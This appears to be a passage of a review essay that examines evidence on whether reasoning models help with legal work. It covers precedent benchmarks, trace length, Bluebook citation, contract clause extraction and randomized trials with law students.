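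**Task 3** is to find all the significant distinctions. A distinction is significant if one side can emphasise it and the other cannot downplay it. F21 is the only distinction and meets both conditions, so the answer is F21 alone.

A small change to the facts shows how the other definitions work. Suppose the employee in the precedent had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and this factor had a strong path to both notice and a confidential relationship. The earlier plaintiff would then have had support on the same points and still lost. The defendant's lawyer could now downplay F21, and it would no longer be significant.

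In another version of the example, the agreement's path is weak and the earlier plaintiff had also waived confidentiality. The waiver has a strong path to the same concern and issue, so it blocks the agreement. The precedent again has no effective support for the plaintiff, and F21 is again significant, assuming its own path is strong.

### What the models scored

A program generated 253 pairs of cases for each task, with four factors in each case. A symbolic solver, which applies the definitions mechanically, worked out the correct answers, so the results do not depend on a model judge. The prompts contained the definitions, one solved example and, for Tasks 2 and 3, the hierarchy. Unlike in LEXam, the models did not have to remember any law, so the test measures deduction with almost no contribution from knowledge stored in their weights.

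Every model scored 100% on Task 1. The other scores were much lower. The last column shows the Task 3 scores expected from the Task 2 scores under a simple assumption.

| Model | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 3 if four independent judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.09% | 23.32% | 71.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.77% | 21.74% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 78.66% | 33.99% | 38.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.08% | 22.53% | 35.3% |
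| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.82% | 11.46% | 17.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, non-thinking | 30.04% | 0.00% | 0.8% |

The two Qwen3 models share a base model. The thinking model scored 48.6 points higher on Task 2, a difference of more than 12 standard errors, and 34 points higher on Task 3. The gap between DeepSeek-R1 and V3 on LEXam's open questions was 3.4 points.

The non-thinking model's 30.04% is suspiciously low. Zhang and colleagues write that an answer to Task 2 is a pair of yes-or-no values, one for emphasising and one for downplaying, in which case random guessing would score about 25%. However, the prompt they print calls for a single true-or-false value. If they used that prompt, guessing would score 50%, and the model scored more than six standard errors below that. In that case, it must have made the same kind of mistake repeatedly, or often given answers the scoring program could not read.

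The answer format may also have widened the gap. The prompts list the steps to follow but require the analysis as a JSON object, and the printed template has room only for the final answer. A chat model that follows the template literally cannot write out the steps, while a reasoning model can work through them in its trace. Letting the chat model write out its steps first might have narrowed the gap, but the experiment did not test this.

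Task 3 uses exact-match scoring, so a model that finds three of four significant distinctions scores zero, just like one that finds none. Small error rates therefore compound, as they do in LEXam's questions with 32 options. The last column of the table assumes that each problem contains four distinctions, like one that Zhang and colleagues discuss, and that a model judges each distinction as accurately as in Task 2. The model's Task 3 score would then be its Task 2 score to the fourth power.

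This accounts for most of Qwen3's decline. Thinking Qwen3 had an expected score of 38% and scored 34%. Non-thinking Qwen3 was expected to get about two of the 253 problems right and got none, so its score of zero needs little further explanation.

That explanation does not account for GPT-5, which scored 23% when it should have scored 72%. Even if every problem had eight distinctions, the most that two four-factor cases can have, it should have scored 52%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of combining several steps, and they may be right. But the generator also tailored problems to each task, so the Task 3 problems may simply have been harder.

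A third possibility is that the instructions and the answer key did not quite match. For a distinction such as F21, the model is instructed in the printed prompt to look for alternative support in the other case, whereas Zhang and colleagues look for it in the same case in their worked example. Both methods give the same answer there, but they would not always agree. Such a mismatch would lower a strong model's score the most, because a strong model makes few mistakes of its own. Awarding partial credit, or recording which distinctions each model missed, would help to separate these explanations.

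### From factor lists to real cases

In a real dispute, a lawyer first has to find the factors in a long and messy record rather than receive them as a coded list. A model that passes all three tasks might still fail at this step. Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, studied it by training simple classifiers to detect each of the 26 factors from the internal activations of three small models as the models processed short passages. The classifiers separated passages with a factor from passages without it almost perfectly.

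However, a classifier that used only the words and word pairs in the passages did nearly as well, so the result may reflect typical wording rather than a grasp of the legal concept. The passages were also artificial and only two to four sentences long.

Another option is to use a language model for the reading and a program for the deduction. Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* by predicting the outcomes that a formal theory of precedent would give for invented credit-card applications. When the new application had ten factors, GPT-4o with instructions for the method was right 28% of the time with one default outcome and 44% with the other. The combined system was right 98% and 96% of the time, respectively.

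With only six factors, the combined system did worse than GPT-4o alone, scoring 24% and 46% against GPT-4o's 64% and 54%. The language model too often marked irrelevant earlier cases as relevant, and the program then reasoned correctly from the wrong set of cases. Both language models tested were older chat models, so a reasoning model might need the program less.

The models in the precedent experiment are also old. They date from mid-2025, and later studies of similar tasks do not repeat the experiment with newer ones, so the best models of late 2026 may get more than a third of Task 3 right. Age matters less for the Qwen3 comparison because its two models have the same date and base.

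### Longer traces and wrong answers

Zhang and colleagues took their title from a second result. Most of the models wrote longer traces when they got the answer wrong. These are the average numbers of reasoning tokens:

| Model | Task 2, right | Task 2, wrong | Task 3, right | Task 3, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,081 | 4,456 | 6,126 | 7,355 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1,568 | 1,865 | 3,607 | 4,077 |
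| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 9,246 | 10,872 | 15,393 | 16,134 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5,088 | 5,250 | 15,263 | 15,290 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2,977 | 2,951 | 7,371 | 6,896 |

They call the pattern consistent and suggest that models "overthink" hard problems, looping without finding the solution, but the evidence for this is weaker than they imply. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote more when it was right on both tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's two averages on Task 3 differ by only 27 tokens. The largest relative difference, GPT-5's 45% on Task 2, is based on only 20 wrong answers.

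The bigger problem is that harder questions could cause both longer answers and more errors. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions with 2,000 tokens each and gets 95 right, then answers 100 hard ones with 6,000 tokens each and gets 50 right. Its right answers average about 3,400 tokens and its wrong ones about 5,600, even though length had no effect on whether it got any individual question right.

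Comparing several answers to the same question removes this problem. *ShorterBetter* (2025) compared ten answers to each of 150 mathematics problems, using two small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. On problems that a model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, its wrong answers were on average more than 5,000 tokens longer than its right ones. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that harder mathematics questions need longer traces, but that the correct answers to any single question are typically shorter than the wrong ones.

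So difficulty is probably not the whole explanation, at least in mathematics. But even comparing answers to the same question does not show that the extra length caused the error. A model may make a mistake early and then keep writing because its results do not fit together.

Shorter traces are not always better, either. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss on mathematics problems rose with trace length and then fell. According to *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), length matters mainly for questions that a model can solve some of the time. Accuracy on those questions peaked when a trace was about as long as the average correct one, or slightly shorter. Length made little difference on questions that were very easy or far too hard for the model.

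On balance, Zhang and colleagues' evidence is more favourable to thinking than their title. The Qwen3 model with a trace did far better than the one without. Zhang and colleagues also compare two traces for the same Task 3 problem. Qwen3 repeated the definitions and restated its goal several times, but it applied the rules methodically. The trace from gpt-oss-120b was much shorter and missed a link in the hierarchy, so the model wrongly counted a distinction as significant. The longer trace was better in this case, though a single problem is weak evidence.

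Comparisons between models do not settle the matter either. GPT-5 beat Qwen3 on Task 2 with a third of the tokens, but this does not show that Qwen3 would improve by writing less. A direct test would run one model on the same problems at several levels of reasoning effort. Zhang and colleagues did not do this, and they ran gpt-oss-120b only at medium effort.

### The same two models on German law

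Nagl and colleagues tested the same pair of Qwen3 models and found a much smaller difference. GPT-5.4-mini graded the answers out of 100.

| Task | Thinking | Non-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Full solutions to 15 German cases | 41.3 | 37.8 |
| 531 short questions on German legal principles | 67.3 | 63.3 |

The first gap could easily be due to chance, because it is based on about 30 solutions from each model. The second is probably real, but each answer cost about 43 times as much with thinking. Both gaps are small compared with the roughly 28-point gap between Qwen3 with thinking and the leading models on the full cases.

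Thinking added 49 points in one legal test but only about four on the full cases. The gain on the full cases was probably small because, as with LEXam's open questions, the non-thinking model wrote out its reasoning in its answer. Its solutions averaged 1,356 words, twice the thinking model's 678.

That cannot explain the results on the short questions, where both models wrote fewer than 80 words. Those questions depend more on knowledge of German law, and most of the two models' knowledge comes from the same pretraining. The scoring also differs, and a grader who gives partial credit will record a smaller gap than a program that accepts only exact matches.

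The two studies are consistent if a reasoning trace helps most when a problem needs many deductions that build on each other, the prompt supplies the law, and the answer has no room for intermediate steps. Few legal tasks meet all three conditions.

### Formal validity and everyday judgment

In the precedent experiment, the correct answer followed from the stated definitions, but ordinary reasoning does not always work that way. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) examines inferences on which standard logic and everyday judgment disagree. From "You are obliged to tell the truth", standard logic allows the conclusion "You are obliged to tell the truth or lie", which sounds absurd. Most people would conclude "You may have cake" from "You may have cake or fruit", but the standard logic of permission does not allow this.

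Ozeki and colleagues assembled 200 problems, 20 for each of ten patterns of inference, and asked models whether the conclusion follows. Gemini 3 Flash generated most of the problems from a few examples, and annotators with expertise in logic chose which to keep. Logic and everyday judgment give different answers on six of the ten patterns. On the other four, the reasoning models gave the shared answer every time. On the six, they tended to give the logical answer. The table shows the share of answers that matched everyday judgment in two pairs of models, each pair built on the same base model. The chat models were told to reason step by step.

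| Model pair | Type of inference | Reasoning | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | Valid but unacceptable | 2.5% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3 30B | Acceptable but invalid | 40.0% | 55.4% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Valid but unacceptable | 22.5% | 42.5% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Acceptable but invalid | 34.6% | 47.9% |

Part of this may be a difference in how the models read the question. "Does B follow from A?" can reasonably mean "does it follow logically?", and a model that takes it that way has not made a mistake. Ozeki and colleagues measured how instructions change the answers with a score called formalist bias:

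FB = (share of answers that follow logic) − (share that follow everyday judgment)

Ozeki and colleagues calculated the score only on problems where the two interpretations disagree. Without further instructions, the Qwen3 reasoning model scored 0.722 − 0.275 = +0.447. Adding two short sentences to the prompt asking for an everyday interpretation changed its score to −0.519, reversing its preference. The scores of the two gpt-oss models moved only to about zero. Ozeki and colleagues took the "everyday" labels from the literature in logic and linguistics, and have not yet checked the individual problems against the judgments of a large group of people.

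A preference for formal validity can matter in law because statutes and contracts are full of permissions and obligations. If a lease allows a tenant to keep "a cat or a dog", a court would surely let the tenant choose a cat, and a model that hesitated over whether that inference was formally valid would give bad advice.

Exceptions are harder to handle because new facts can often overturn a legal conclusion, whereas in standard logic a valid conclusion stays valid whatever premises are added. For example, a signed contract is binding unless one party obtained the signature by fraud. Zhang and Ashley describe even a CATO factor as "defeasible", meaning that other facts can defeat the conclusion it supports.

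When a rule states its exceptions, a model can treat them as further conditions, like the holiday extension in the deadline example. But courts also read unwritten exceptions into rules. If a by-law bans vehicles from a park, most lawyers would not apply it to an ambulance on an emergency call. Ozeki and colleagues' results cannot show whether a model trained on problems with a single checkable answer would be more likely than a chat model to apply the ban, because none of their ten patterns includes a rule with an exception.

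Chat models can also follow rules strictly. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the chat model GPT-4o a war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied whether the precedent favoured conviction and whether the defendant was sympathetic, a legally irrelevant factor. When the precedent favoured conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while most of the judges reversed it. Law students behaved more like GPT-4o than like the judges.

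Posner and Saran point out that whether GPT-4o or the judges decided better depends on what one thinks judges should do. Sympathy for a defendant is also different from an exception that the law recognises. Researchers could test whether reasoning training makes the problem worse by giving matched models cases in which courts departed from the wording of a rule and similar cases in which they applied it as written.

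## Citation form and contract clause extraction

Some legal tasks, such as formatting a citation or copying the termination clause out of a contract, need very little inference but must be done exactly, because one wrong character can spoil the result. In the precedent experiment, the models benefited from having room to reason because each deduction built on earlier ones, but citation rules are mostly independent of one another. A lawyer has to know the many rules, notice when each applies and follow it precisely, and it is not obvious that a longer reasoning trace helps with any of that.

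### The Bluebook

*The Bluebook* is the standard manual of legal citation in the United States. In more than 500 pages, it prescribes the abbreviations, order, punctuation and typeface for almost every kind of source. It has one format for practitioners' documents, such as briefs, and another for articles in law reviews, the academic journals that law students edit.

In 2020, for example, the Supreme Court of Missouri decided a case between Gary Mitchell and Don Phillips. The decision begins on page 120 of volume 596 of the South Western Reporter, third series. A practitioner cites it like this:

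*Mitchell v. Phillips*, 596 S.W.3d 120 (Mo. 2020)

One rule requires the reporter's abbreviation to include the series. "596 S.W. 120" is nearly correct but refers to the first series, which has no volume 596. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) explains that verifying a citation means checking each part in this way and checking that the parts agree with one another.

In *Bye-bye, Bluebook?*, Dahl (2025) gave five models 866 exercises in the practitioner format, and they got 69% to 74% right. In the 2026 version, Dahl and Martínez expanded the test to 2,058 queries in the practitioner and academic formats and used six newer models. The practitioner queries come from textbooks and the academic ones from footnotes in the *Harvard Law Review*. Each query supplies the source's details, so the test does not measure whether models invent cases. However, one model made up a reporter citation for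 an unpublished decision.

An answer is correct only if it matches the expert's citation exactly, including italics and small capitals, apart from trivial differences such as curly or straight quotation marks. The headline scores use the 914 queries that ask for a whole citation, weighted by how often each kind of source appears in the *Harvard Law Review*. The six models averaged 42.6%, and the best, Claude Opus 5, scored 51.3%. These scores are lower than those from the 2025 test, but the later test adds the academic format and weights the tasks differently, so the drop does not show that models got worse.

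### GPT-5.6 Sol with and without thinking

For a same-weights comparison, Dahl and Martínez ran GPT-5.6 Sol without thinking and then at medium effort.

| Format | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Practitioner | 66.3% | 69.7% |
| Academic | 18.1% | 25.3% |
| Average | 42.2% | 47.5% |

Thinking helped slightly in both formats. The gain in the practitioner format could easily be chance. Twenty queries about court filings make up 19% of that score, so four more correct answers on them could produce the whole gain.

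Typeface accounts for just over half of the remaining academic errors. With thinking on, the model got 74.7% of the academic citations wrong by weight, or 35.5% if the scoring ignores typeface. Dahl and Martínez also attribute most of the gain from thinking to better typography. They let the models mark italics and small capitals with simple tags, so display limits did not cause the typeface errors.

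With thinking turned off, the model got none of the full case citations in the academic format right, but it got 79.4% of the shortened ones that follow a full citation. Law review footnotes print the case name in ordinary type in a full citation and in italics in a shortened one. Italicising every case name, as practitioners do, would produce this pattern, so the model seems to have repeated one typographic mistake.

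Other errors were more serious. One answer labelled a 1909 decision of Kentucky's highest court "Ky. Ct. App." instead of "Ky.", and so attributed it to a lower court. Kentucky's highest court was the Court of Appeals until 1976, and a state's abbreviation alone stands for its highest court. Another answer left out the author of an article.

### Five law review competitions

Many law reviews choose some of their editors through a "write-on" competition, which includes a Bluebook exam. In 2025, Dahl and Martínez entered reasoning models in the competitions of five leading law reviews. They used o3 for four of the exams. OpenAI retired o3 during the study, so they used GPT-5 in reasoning mode for the fifth. At two of the schools, the graders knew which paper a model had written.

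| School | Applicants | Last place admitted | Model's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 291 | 58th | 131st |
| 2 | 157 | 55th | 133rd |
| 3 | 119 | 60th | 119th |
| 4 | 85 | 45th | 44th |
| 5 | Not known | 32nd | Below 32nd |

The model came last at School 3 and beat more than half of the applicants at School 1. At School 4 it ranked just inside the cutoff, but its score was well below the minimum for admission without remedial training. These rankings probably overstate its command of the Bluebook, because many of the exams also gave points for proofreading, which it did well.

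No chat model sat the exams, so they measure how good two reasoning models from 2025 were and not how much reasoning contributed.

### Ignorance or unreliable execution

Thinking may add so little to this kind of work for at least three reasons. The model may not know the rule, in which case it has nothing to apply, however long it reasons. It may know the rule but apply it unreliably. Or it may add material, such as an explanation or a neighbouring sentence, that lowers its score when the task requires an exact answer.

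To test whether ignorance of the rules caused the errors, Dahl and Martínez put the relevant pages of the Bluebook into the prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol's score without thinking rose from 42.2% to 63.1%, a much larger gain than thinking had produced. Turning on thinking as well again added only a little. A large part of the problem was therefore that the model didn't know the rules or failed to recall them, although some of the gain came from typography, since the pages include correctly formatted examples.

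The model still failed over a third of the test when given the rules. For statutes cited from an electronic database, it scored 10.5% both with and without them. These citations need several abbreviations for the date and legislative session through which the database is current. If the excerpts contained the relevant rule, the model did not lack the information, but it may have failed to find it in the text, which ran from about 17,000 to 67,000 tokens.

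In another experiment, a program, rather than the model, applied the citation rules. The model classified the source and filled in a record with fields such as party names, volume, page and court, which the program turned into a citation. When Dahl and Martínez gave the program correct records, it produced the right citation for every query in the benchmark they had used to develop it, and for 98.2% of 228 new queries. Nearly all of the combined system's errors must therefore come from the model's reading of the query.

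| Set-up | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 42.2% | 51.3% |
| Model with thinking | 47.5% | Not reported |
| Model with the rules | 63.1% | Not reported |
| Model and rule engine | 78.9% | 85.5% |

The 85.5% is the best result in the study, but the fair comparison with 63.1% is GPT-5.6 Sol's 78.9%. That model's score on electronic statutes rose from 10.5% to 57.9%, so in many cases it could identify the parts of the citation but not assemble them correctly. This is good evidence of unreliable execution, but some of the gain may come from worked examples, which only the prompts for filling in the records included.

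The rule engine works because the Bluebook's rules can be written as code. It would not help with a task such as finding a clause, where the wording varies between contracts.

### Extracting clauses from contracts

When one company buys another, the buyer's lawyers read the other company's contracts for clauses that could cause trouble, such as a ban on transferring the contract to a new owner. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models on this work using CUAD, a collection of commercial contracts in which trained law students had marked 41 kinds of clause. Each of the 4,128 test items paired a contract with a question, such as "On what date is the contract effective?" The models had to copy out the relevant sentences exactly or reply "No related clause", which was the correct reply for about 70% of the items.

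Liu and colleagues calculate their main measure, F1, from three kinds of outcome. A true positive (TP) is an output that contains the whole marked passage. A false negative (FN) is an output that omits some or all of it. A false positive (FP) is text returned when the contract does not contain the requested clause.

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The other measure, Jaccard similarity, is the overlap between the words in the output (A) and the words in the marked passage (B):

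J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard similarity is the number of words that appear in both the model's answer and the marked passage, divided by the number that appear in either. Liu and colleagues average it over the questions that have a marked passage.

Suppose the marked passage is "Either party may end this agreement on sixty days' notice" (ten words), and the next sentence in the contract is "The supplier must then return all confidential documents without delay" (ten different words). Three models give these answers:

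| Output | Words in both | Words in either | Jaccard | Outcome for F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences | 10 | 20 | 0.5 | True positive |
| "may end this agreement on sixty days' notice" | 8 | 10 | 0.8 | False negative |
| "No related clause" | 0 | 13 | 0 | False negative |

The over-long answer has a lower Jaccard score than the cut-short one but counts as a success for F1. The cut-short answer fails, and it omits who may end the agreement, which a lawyer would need to know. A model that starts trimming its extracts could therefore gain on Jaccard and lose on F1, and adding text around the right clause would have the opposite effect.

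Here are the scores of the Qwen3 models with thinking off and on. Two of the models are quantised, meaning they store their weights with fewer bits to save memory.

| Model | F1, off | F1, on | Jaccard, off | Jaccard, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.411 | 0.075 | 0.337 | 0.300 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.530 | 0.540 | 0.340 | 0.391 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.473 | 0.387 | 0.400 | 0.421 |
| Qwen3 8B, quantised (FP8) | 0.491 | 0.307 | 0.313 | 0.399 |
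| Qwen3 8B, quantised (AWQ) | 0.475 | 0.187 | 0.303 | 0.374 |

Thinking raised Jaccard and lowered F1 in three of the five models. The 4B model got worse on both measures, and the full 8B model got slightly better on both. Liu and colleagues conclude that thinking makes extracts more concise but less correct, probably because the models overcomplicate a simple task and include irrelevant clauses.

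A single score can hide what changed, a point that *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD* (2026) makes about clause extraction in general. Liu and colleagues also report F2, a version of F1 that counts false negatives four times as heavily as false positives. If they pooled all the questions, the two scores together determine how often each model returned the complete passage. They report separately how often it wrongly replied "No related clause", and what remains is the share of incomplete or inexact extracts. These are the results for the questions that had a marked passage:

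| Model | Thinking | Complete | Incomplete or inexact | "No related clause" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Off | 41% | 34% | 25% |
| Qwen3 8B | On | 49% | 40% | 11% |
| Qwen3 14B | Off | 39% | 44% | 17% |
| Qwen3 14B | On | 31% | 58% | 12% |

With thinking on, both models returned text more often, but more of it was incomplete or inexact. Returning text more often also explains the rise in Jaccard, because a wrong "No related clause" scores about zero, and replacing it with even part of the passage raises the average. When the models did return text, the average overlap hardly changed (0.45 to 0.44 for the 8B model and 0.48 in both modes for the 14B), and the extracts did not become more concise.

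Added material explains only part of the result. On questions with no marked passage, the 8B model returned text about 6% of the time with thinking off and 14% with it on, which fits Liu and colleagues' account. The 14B model's rate rose only from 11% to 12%, so its lower F1 came mainly from failing to copy the whole passage, which looks more like unreliable execution. Missing information is an unlikely cause for either model, because the prompt included the contract and the instructions.

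### Other tests of exact instructions

*When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence about added material. The researchers gave models instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a ban on commas, and read over 1,500 cases to see how reasoning had changed the answers. Reasoning helped with strict formats, such as valid JSON, and with unusual wording. It hurt when models focused on the content and missed a simple constraint, or added something helpful that broke one. Some models added commentary to answers that were supposed to contain only a quotation, and such additions would spoil a clause extract.

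The size of the harm depends on the kind of reasoning. Prompting Llama 3 8B to think step by step cut its score from 75.2% to 59.0%. The losses were small in the comparisons with trained reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 90.6% to 90.2% with thinking on, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3% against V3's 85.2%. With 541 prompts, both differences could be noise. *SyntaxBench* (2026) also reports mixed results for exact operations on characters. Thinking made Qwen3.6-27B worse at recognising palindromes and made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B.

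The Qwen3 models in ContractEval are small and date from 2025. *Breaking Bureaucracy* (Baratov, van Stein and Verberne, 2026) tested newer models on a related task, deciding whether a contract supports a statement, contradicts it or does not mention it. When six models had to fill in a template, turning on thinking changed their accuracy by −3.0 to +0.9 points. The template asked for a short explanation before the label, so the models could reason a little even with thinking off.

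Without the template, thinking led to many unusable answers. Qwen-3.5 27B gave no valid label 69% of the time, and its accuracy fell to 26%. About 83% of the answers that did contain a label were correct, so the failure was mostly in the format. Baratov and colleagues limited outputs to 5,000 tokens, and some traces may have reached that limit before giving a label.

Larger recent models can also return too much. In *A Few Good Clauses*, Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) asked models to extract 26 items, such as the governing law, from each of 24 contracts. GPT-5.4 found 90% of the marked items, but only 69% of what it returned was correct. Lincoln and colleagues work for Onit, whose own extraction model came first in the test. They did not compare thinking with non-thinking runs.

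In a task that calls for more judgment, reasoning models may add unwanted objections. In *When Reasoning Becomes Overthinking*, Wardas (2026) asked models whether clauses in German employment contracts were legal. Raising the reasoning effort lowered their accuracy, and the chat model GPT-4.1 beat GPT-5, with an F1 of 0.60 averaged over the categories. Wardas found that the reasoning models followed the instructions and understood the law well enough, but read ambiguous terms too critically.

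## Trials with law students and law professors

In the tests so far, researchers graded what the model wrote. A lawyer would normally check that text before using it, and could strike out the unfounded objections in the kind of overcritical contract review that Wardas describes. The quality of the finished work therefore depends on the person as well as the model, and a better model does not always lead to better work.

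Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and a person reviews each answer. Write a for the share of questions the model gets right, k for the share of its right answers that the person keeps, and c for the share of its wrong answers that the person corrects. The accuracy of the finished work is

T = a × k + (1 − a) × c

With invented values of a = 0.90, k = 0.95 and c = 0.60, T is 91.5%. If a new model is right 95% of the time and the person behaves as before, T rises to 93.3%, so a five-point improvement in the model raises the accuracy of the finished work by less than two points. If the person also comes to trust the new model and corrects only 20% of its errors, T is 91.3%, slightly lower than with the old model.

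Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, measured the accuracy of a tool, of people, and of people using the tool. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who did not respond to a lawsuit. The researchers had 66 law students check whether debt collectors' court papers met seven legal requirements, and chose at random which students could use the tool. It ran on the chat model GPT-4.1, retrieved passages from the case file and quoted them beside each recommendation. Here are the accuracy rates for three of the requirements:

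| Requirement | Students alone | Tool alone | Students with tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date proved and claim filed in time | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Debtor's address proved | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Request consistent with the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

Across all seven requirements, the tool raised students' accuracy by 5.3 points and cut their time by 26%. Students with the tool scored slightly higher than the tool alone on six requirements, although those differences may be due to chance. On the last requirement in the table, the tool was more accurate than the students, but they benefited little from using it.

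### The trial of o1-preview and Vincent AI

In the main trial of a reasoning model in legal work, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (*AI-Powered Lawyering*, 2026) gave 127 law students from the universities of Minnesota and Michigan six assignments typical of a junior lawyer's work. According to Needham (*New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*, 2025), working lawyers helped to develop the assignments, which included an email to a client, a legal memo, an analysis of a complaint and a contract.

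Each student did two assignments without AI, two with o1-preview (an early version of OpenAI's o1) and two with Vincent AI, a legal research tool from vLex that retrieves legal sources and supplies ready-made prompts. According to the trial's registration, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (Barry and colleagues, 2024), three groups of students rotated through the conditions, so about 42 students did each assignment in each condition. Law professors graded the work from 1 to 7 on accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism, and the overall quality score was the average of the five. Students reported how long they spent on each assignment.

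A draft appeared in March 2025. The legal news site LawNext reported these results from it, all relative to working without AI:

| Measure | o1-preview | Vincent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, in four of six assignments | +10% to +28% | +8% to +15% |
| Time, in five of six assignments | −12% to −28% | −14% to −37% |
| Productivity | +34% to +140% | +38% to +115% |
| Hallucinations in all the work | 11 | 3 |

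Most of the gain in quality came from clarity, organisation and professionalism, which make up three-fifths of the overall score. If each of those three rose from 4 to 5 and the other two components stayed at 4, overall quality would rise by 15%, matching Vincent AI's largest gain, even if the legal content did not improve.

o1-preview also improved the depth of students' analysis in three assignments. The evidence on accuracy was mixed for both tools. o1-preview clearly improved accuracy only where students had to concentrate on a single document that came with the assignment, in this case a complaint. This fits the pattern in the precedent experiment, where a reasoning trace helped a great deal when the prompt supplied everything the model needed to know.

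Neither tool improved quality on the one transactional assignment, a non-disclosure agreement. These agreements follow standard forms, so there may be little analysis for a reasoning model to improve, but one assignment is not enough to tell.

The students produced about 254 pieces of work with each tool, so hallucinations were rare with both. If hallucinations were independent and equally likely with either tool, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3 would happen about 6% of the time. According to the draft's abstract, students who used Vincent AI had about as many hallucinations in their work as students who used no AI.

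In the published article, Schwarcz and colleagues report productivity gains of 50% to 130% in five of the six assignments. The draft had given separate ranges of 34% to 140% for o1-preview and 38% to 115% for Vincent AI. In both versions, the largest gains were in complex work such as drafting persuasive letters and analysing complaints.

Even the revised productivity figures seem high given the draft's results for quality and time. Barry and colleagues define productivity as quality divided by minutes. If o1-preview's largest gain in quality (28%) and largest saving in time (28%) had occurred in the same assignment, productivity would have risen by 1.28 / 0.72 − 1 = 78%.

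A likely explanation is that the researchers calculated a ratio for each student and then averaged the ratios, which gives the fastest students a lot of weight. Suppose two students both score 5, one in 10 minutes and the other in 60. Their ratios average 0.29 points per minute, but together they earned 10 points in 70 minutes, or 0.14 per minute. The time figures are more useful to a firm that wants to know how many hours it would save.

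### The earlier trial with GPT-4

Schwarcz and colleagues contrast their results with those of an earlier trial, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024). After about two hours of video training in how to use the chat model GPT-4, 59 Minnesota law students each completed four assignments in the summer of 2023, two with the model and two without. For each assignment, one of the three researchers graded all the work without knowing who had used GPT-4.

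| Assignment | Grade without GPT-4 | Grade with GPT-4 | Difference in standard deviations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 3.14 | 3.31 | +0.29 | −24% |
| Contract | 3.00 | 3.24 | +0.43 | −32% |
| Section of an employee handbook | 3.20 | 3.26 | +0.17 | −21% |
| Client memo | 2.92 | 2.85 | −0.10 | −12% |

All four time savings were statistically significant, but the gain in quality was significant only for the contract. The fourth column shows the difference in grades divided by the standard deviation among students without GPT-4. By that measure, the gain on the contract was not small.

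Weaker students gained the most from GPT-4 on the complaint and the contract. A student who scored one grade point higher on other assignments could expect to score 0.66 points higher on the complaint without GPT-4, but only 0.16 points higher with it.

The design may have affected which assignments appeared to benefit from GPT-4. One group used it for the complaint and the contract, and the other used it for the handbook and the memo. If the first group was better at this kind of work, GPT-4 would have looked more useful than it was on the first two assignments and less useful on the last two. The groups had nearly the same first-semester grades, so any such difference was probably modest. But if the first group was better by even 0.1 grade points, GPT-4's true effects were about 0.07 on the complaint, 0.14 on the contract, 0.17 on the handbook and 0.03 on the memo, which are much more even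 than the measured effects.

### Whether reasoning models are different in kind

LawNext quotes the draft's conclusion that reasoning models represent "a difference in kind" from earlier models such as GPT-4, and not only in degree. The argument is that GPT-4 made students faster but barely improved their work, while o1-preview improved both quality and depth of analysis. However, no students in the later trial used a chat model on its own, so the claim depends on comparing two separate trials. Barry and colleagues had described any such comparison as exploratory because the assignments were different, and much else differed too:

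| | GPT-4 trial | o1-preview trial |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | June to August 2023 | October to November 2024 |
| Students | 59, from one university | 127, from two |
| Assignments | Four | Six others |
| Grading | One grade on a 4.0 scale | Five criteria, each from 1 to 7 |

The grading scales alone make the percentages hard to compare. In the GPT-4 trial, a 28% gain on the complaint-drafting assignment would have required an average grade of 4.02 on a 4.0 scale. That trial also reported only one grade per assignment, so it cannot show whether GPT-4 improved the depth of students' analysis.

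The results for contracts also suggest that the assignments and the grading mattered. GPT-4 significantly improved quality only on a contract, but in the later trial a contract was the only kind of work that the newer tools did not improve. Reasoning training is unlikely to have made a model less useful for drafting contracts. More likely, drafting a two-page agreement with a house painter differs from drafting a non-disclosure agreement, or the graders looked for different things.

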